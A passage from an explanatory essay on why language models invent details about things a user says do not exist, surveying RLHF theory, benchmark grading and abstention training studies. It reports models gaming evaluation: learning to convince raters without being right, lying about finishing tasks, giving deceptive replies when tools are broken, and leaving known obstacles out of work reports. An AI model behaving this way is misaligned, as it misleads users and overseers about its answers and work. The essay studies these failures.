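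Testing one model would not show which stage is responsible in all models. Each version keeps what it learned in earlier stages, so a rise after DPO might depend on the fine-tuning that came before. Olmo 3 would be a good second test because its RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, while its Think and Instruct versions went through the same stages as each other with different data. If invented details rose at fine-tuning in one of these two and at DPO in the other, the cause would probably be the training examples rather than the method.

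## What training rewards when there is nothing to describe

Many people would explain the invented date by what developers reward. On this view, a model gives a date for Methods in Intelligent Human because dates earned higher scores than denials during training, and one sentence from the user is too little to undo that. The argument has three premises:

1. The people or programs that score replies give higher scores to answers than to denials.
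2. Training on those scores makes answering the model's default.
3. The default outweighs a sentence that users rarely write, such as "No conference of this name exists."

The argument depends on all three, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The step from scores to a default is the easiest to state precisely.

### How a preference becomes a default

In RLHF, developers look for the model π that maximises

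E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The model before reinforcement learning is π_ref, and the second term is the penalty for moving away from it. A larger β means a stronger penalty. (The formula for training on values in the previous section used β for the inverse, so there a larger β meant a weaker one.)

The best possible model has a simple form:

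π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so people often write the solution as π ∝ π_ref·exp(r/β). If π* is the normalized right-hand side, the objective for a given prompt rearranges to β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π*.

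Suppose the starting model sees the question about the conference together with the nonexistence statement. It denies that the conference exists nine times out of ten and gives a date once. The reward model scores the date 1 point higher than the denial, and β is 0.3. After training, the odds of a date are

(1/9) × exp(1/0.3) ≈ 0.111 × 28 ≈ 3.1

which is a probability of about 76%. A model that handled the statement well 90% of the time now gets it wrong three times out of four. These numbers are invented, and a gap of 1 point means nothing until β is known. With this β, dates become more common than denials once the gap exceeds about 0.66.

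The example depends on a reward that does not vary with the user's statement. A reward model can respond to the statement, because the statement is part of x and the model receives all of x. The table shows the result for the same starting model and penalty when the reward model does so.

| How the reward model treats the statement | Score for a date minus score for a denial | Replies that give a date |
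|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | +1 | 76% |
| Drops its preference for a date | 0 | 10% |
| Prefers the denial | −1 | 0.4% |

So RLHF could as easily remove the failure as cause it.

The model can still respond to the statement after training, even if the reward doesn't depend on it. Training multiplies the odds of a date by 28 whether or not the statement is there. If the starting model gave a date half the time without the statement, the trained model would do so 97% of the time without it and 76% with it. The statement divides the odds by nine in both models. If the starting model had denied the conference 999 times out of 1,000 when given the statement, the trained model would still give a date in fewer than 3% of replies. Training can therefore lead the model to usually give a date despite the statement if the starting model responded weakly to it, but not if it responded strongly.

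The formula describes the best reply to every prompt, but developers train on a limited set of prompts, and probably few of those say that something doesn't exist and then ask for details about it. The reward model and the chat model therefore have to extrapolate from ordinary questions to such prompts, and the formula can't predict how they will do it.

A preference for dates over denials also doesn't explain why the failing reply ends with a denial. A reward could favour the contradiction if raters gave some credit for supplying the date and more for also acknowledging what the user said. Suppose the starting model gives a plain denial 90% of the time, a date alone 5% of the time and a date followed by a denial 5% of the time, and the rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively. With β at 0.3, the contradictory reply would rise to 55%. This explanation is speculative. A careful rater would surely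 mark down a reply that contradicts itself, but one hurrying through long replies might not.

### Guessing in an exam

The best-developed argument that scoring favours invented answers is about tests. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which DeepSeek-V3 was told to give the first author's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three different dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All were wrong, since the birthday is in autumn.

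On their account, such errors begin in pretraining. A base model can learn a famous birthday from many mentions, but no pattern in the text helps with a birthday it has seen once or never. They prove that producing valid statements is at least as hard, in a specific sense, as telling valid statements from invalid ones:

rate of false statements ≳ 2 × rate of misclassified statements

Birthdays are arbitrary facts, so if 20% of those in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This estimate assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often it is right. Ordinary pretraining pushes a model towards calibration. A model could avoid the errors by always replying "I don't know", but it would then predict text poorly.

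Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests discourage this because most of them give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing scores better even when p is 1 in 365. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

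Their remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state the threshold t in the question. The average score for a guess is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so a guess pays only if the model is more than t confident. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

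Benchmarks influence training indirectly, because developers want good scores and choose their training accordingly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article on the same research, states that scoreboards counting only accuracy motivate developers to build models that guess.

This explains why a model guesses when it is unsure of a real fact, such as Kalai's birthday, where a guess might be right. An invented conference is a slightly different case because no date for it can be right. A model that was sure the conference was invented would gain nothing by guessing a date under right-or-wrong grading, and would lose points if wrong answers were penalized. It would earn the point by replying that there is no such conference, if the marking scheme listed that as the correct answer. The proof that abstaining is never the best choice also assumes that some other reply is correct,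 and for an invented conference only that denial could be.

A model that assigned some probability to the user being wrong would have a tiny incentive to guess. But it seems more likely that training creates a habit of answering, which extends to questions where answering can't earn reward.

### When "I don't know" never earns a point

Reinforcement learning can produce such a habit quickly. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Each problem included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but every problem had an answer, so that reply never earned a reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterward.

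One example resembles accommodation. The problem was to find which number had been erased from a set of consecutive positive integers. The researchers had deleted the information that the integers started at 1, so there was no single answer. The trained model assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. After this training, the same Qwen model declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy on ordinary school problems was 85%, compared with 90% after standard training. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, hardly changed until 30% of the training problems were unanswerable.

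The researchers also report that the lesson carried over to factual questions without answers, such as where all aliens live. Qwen declined 99% of these, up from 9%. But all the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematical, so a model that had learned to decline every factual question would have scored just as well.

This experiment is good evidence that a reward can teach a model to disregard a sentence in its prompt, though the sentence only permitted the model to decline to answer.

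Training for reasoning has a similar effect in AbstentionBench, a large test of unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the instruction-tuned models they came from. Abstention fell by 24% on average. Letting s1.1 reason at greater length made it more accurate on answerable problems but no better at declining to answer the others, and sometimes worse. The researchers suspect the cause is a reward that favours definite answers. If so, the two models acquired the effect indirectly, since developers trained both to imitate reasoning written by other models.

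The reasoning often expressed doubt, but the final answer did not reflect it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can recognise internally, to some extent, whether a problem is solvable, but fail to abstain when it is not. If that is right, telling a model that something does not exist may not be enough. The statement makes it easy to recognise that the question has no answer, but the model still has to base its reply on that.

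When Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt describing when a model should decline to answer, both reasoning and ordinary models abstained more often, with little increase in mistaken abstentions. The prompt therefore reduced the tendency to answer even in models whose training had strengthened it.

### What raters reward

Programs that check mathematical answers give no credit for "I don't know" unless someone designs them to. People who compare replies can choose to reward it. No published study seems to have tested whether they prefer an invented date to a reply that there is no date when the user has said that the thing doesn't exist.

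The InstructGPT paper contains evidence for and against the reward argument. OpenAI told the people labelling its training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness, which might favour a confident answer. But it also told them to reward epistemic humility. The researchers suspected that this was why InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much on simple questions, which is nearly the opposite of what the argument predicts.

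*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (ICLR 2025) is the work most often cited for the claim that raters reward falsehood. Its experiments covered programming problems and questions about long stories. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks.

A 2026 critique in ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the story task. The code cut the stories so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to choose the right answer. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the chat model's argument, not the story. The chat model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, since the reward model lacked the information to distinguish right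 answers from wrong ones. In the critics' reruns of the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

The critics then gave both models enough of the story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, the model learned very little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

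The original paper's first author replied that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. The critics answer that those judges had other help deciding which argument was correct. That seems fair, but the critics' own evidence is also limited, because they reran only one version of the story task, with a general-purpose reward model, and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

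The reward model in the original experiment lacked the text it needed, so it could score replies only on how persuasive their wording was. A rater judging a reply about the invented conference, Methods in Intelligent Human, can see the user's denial that it exists and doesn't need to look anything up. The corrected experiment is therefore the closer comparison, and in it RLHF made the model more accurate.

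### Habits that need no preference for answers

Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model to answer every question, even if nobody compares an answer with a response saying that the thing doesn't exist. The correction about text-davinci-002 is a reason not to attribute habits to RLHF when they may come from demonstrations.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same models in several ways and tested them on four sets of factual questions. The table gives average results for Llama 3.1 8B without access to documents. The last column gives the share of responses that were neither correct nor wrong.

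| Further training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Imitating correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Imitating correct answers, or "I don't know" where the model never succeeded | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reward with a neutral score for declining | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

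Models stopped declining altogether after training that imitated correct answers and after reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. After RLHF, Llama declined somewhat more often than before, while Qwen2.5 7B declined about 16% of the time both before and after. This counts against the idea that human preferences are the main source of the habit of answering. It isn't decisive, because both models had already been through instruction tuning, so the comparison shows only the effect of another round of RLHF.

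The two imitation rows differ in how the researchers treated questions beyond the model's knowledge. They sampled 256 answers to each training question. If none was correct, the second method replaced the true answer with "I don't know", which raised the rate of declining from zero to nearly half.

Kang and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation that fits this result. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, they argue that a model's replies to unfamiliar questions tend to mirror the replies attached to unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. Suppose a person writing demonstrations looks up when an obscure conference began and writes down the year. The model has no knowledge from which to derive that year, but it can learn that a question about an unfamiliar conference calls for a plausible year.

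This account works even if all the demonstrations are true and nobody prefers false answers to denials. It explains well why a model invents a date when the only problem is an unfamiliar name. It doesn't explain why the model would still invent one after the user has said the thing doesn't exist, unless the habit is strong enough to override that statement.

Another possible cause is that the training data contain too few questions with false premises, which the InstructGPT paper gives as the likely reason InstructGPT sometimes accepted such premises. Conversations that say something doesn't exist and also ask for details about it, in either order, must be rarer still. If this is the cause, training neither rewarded nor corrected the invented date in such a conversation.

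These explanations are hard to tell apart by their remedies, since adding examples of good denials should help whichever is right. Scoring replies with an existing reward model would be more informative. An experimenter could write a date and a denial for each of several hundred invented names, and compare

r(date) − r(denial)

with and without the nonexistence statement in the prompt. If the difference stayed positive with the statement present, the reward would be favouring the failure directly. If it turned negative, the reward model would be handling the statement correctly, and a shortage of such prompts in training would be the better explanation. Several open reward models exist, so this would cost far less than the comparison of training stages, but nobody seems to have published it.

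### Teaching a model to decline

If training can teach a model to answer everything, it should also be able to teach the opposite. In *TruthRL*, the successful reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The right-or-wrong reward gives −1 for both declining and being wrong. The training method samples a group of replies to each question and scores each reply relative to the others:

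advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation

If a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know", the right-or-wrong reward gives both −1, so neither has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the comparison. The three-way reward gives the wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the wrong answer has an advantage of −1 and "I don't know" has an advantage of +1. If a group contains only correct answers and refusals, the refusals have a negative advantage. The same reward therefore discourages declining when the model can find the answer and encourages it when the model can't.

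As the table shows, this cut Llama's wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5% and lowered its correct answers by only about one percentage point. Wei and colleagues found a larger drop in correct answers for Qwen2.5 7B, from 22.7% to 18.6%, while wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

Training can also make an instruction in the prompt more effective. *ConfQA* (2025) describes fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on 3,000 simple questions about facts in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. If the model had answered a question correctly before fine-tuning, the target response was the true answer. Otherwise, it was "I am unsure about the answer". The training prompts included the instruction "Answer only if you are confident". The researchers then tested the original and trained models with and without that instruction.

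| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, question only | 52.0% | 26.0% | 22.0% |
| Original, with the instruction | 47.0% | 26.2% | 26.8% |
| Trained, question only | 49.9% | 17.5% | 33.5% |
| Trained, with the instruction | 31.5% | 5.2% | 63.3% |

The instruction replaced some of the original model's correct answers with refusals without changing the error rate, but in the trained model it cut errors by more than two thirds. It did help the original model on another set of questions, CRAG, where it lowered errors from 25.7% to 20.2%.

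With the instruction, the trained model gave far fewer correct answers. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, it got 4.9% right, compared with 20.0% for the original model without the instruction. The researchers propose having the model search the web whenever it is unsure, and a developer could reasonably accept the drop in a product that does this.

These results suggest that a sentence in the prompt may have little effect until training connects it to a response. But following "only if you are confident" requires the model to judge its own confidence, and the models did this badly. When Llama 3.1 70B reported 80% confidence on CRAG, it was right only 33% of the time. A model doesn't have to judge its confidence to use a statement that something does not exist, so that statement might work without special training even though the confidence instruction did not.

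An informal experiment by the pseudonymous kalomaze, in *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, comes closest to training on the invented conference. Kalomaze took Qwen3-8B, which usually made up answers to detailed questions about invented researchers, and trained a small reward model on pairs of replies. For invented researchers, the preferred reply expressed doubt that the person existed. For real, well-known researchers, the preferred reply answered the question and the rejected one denied knowing them. A reward model can't do well on these pairs by always favouring answers or always favouring denials.

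In the first attempt, the training prompts contained unequal numbers of real and invented people, and the chat model could always gain by raising its score. It began to deny knowledge of real people. kalomaze then balanced the prompts and rewarded the model for matching the range of scores that preferred replies received, instead of exceeding it. After about 300 steps, the model had learned to question whether invented researchers existed without denying knowledge of real ones.

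The post gives these results only in a chart, without percentages. The real people were all famous, and an obscure but real researcher would be a much harder test. But the reward model was only a small addition to Qwen's existing internal state, so that state must already have contained a usable signal, much as the known-entity features in other models suggest. The experiment also shows that preference training can reward denial when denial is correct.

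### Missing images and missing files

In *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), OpenAI described a test that removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. The questions still assume there is a chart, so the correct reply is that the chart is missing. OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

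OpenAI attributes this sort of behaviour partly to reward. A reasoning model may learn to be overconfident, or to lie about finishing a task, because that scores well in training. OpenAI therefore created tasks that GPT-5 couldn't complete and rewarded it for admitting this. Some had broken tools, and others lacked something the request depended on, such as an image.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
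|---|---|---|
| Answers about missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Deceptive replies when browsing tools are broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive replies on impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Abstains when it should on AbstentionBench | 44% | 53% |

The figures come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5. The gains were largest on tests that closely resembled the new training tasks. On AbstentionBench, which covers many other kinds of unanswerable question, GPT-5 still failed to abstain almost half the time. The training therefore seems to have taught the model to notice particular kinds of missing thing, but made it only slightly more ready in general to say that a question has no answer. The two models also differ in other ways, so the new rewards may not account for all of the improvement.

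These prompts did not mention that the image was missing. If they had, the 87% for o3 would probably have been lower.

Newer models still have this problem. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example, a model may be unable to find a file the task requires and not mention this in its report. This omission is different from describing the missing file's contents. OpenAI hasn't shown that rewarding work that looks finished caused the omissions, but such a reward would encourage both behaviors.
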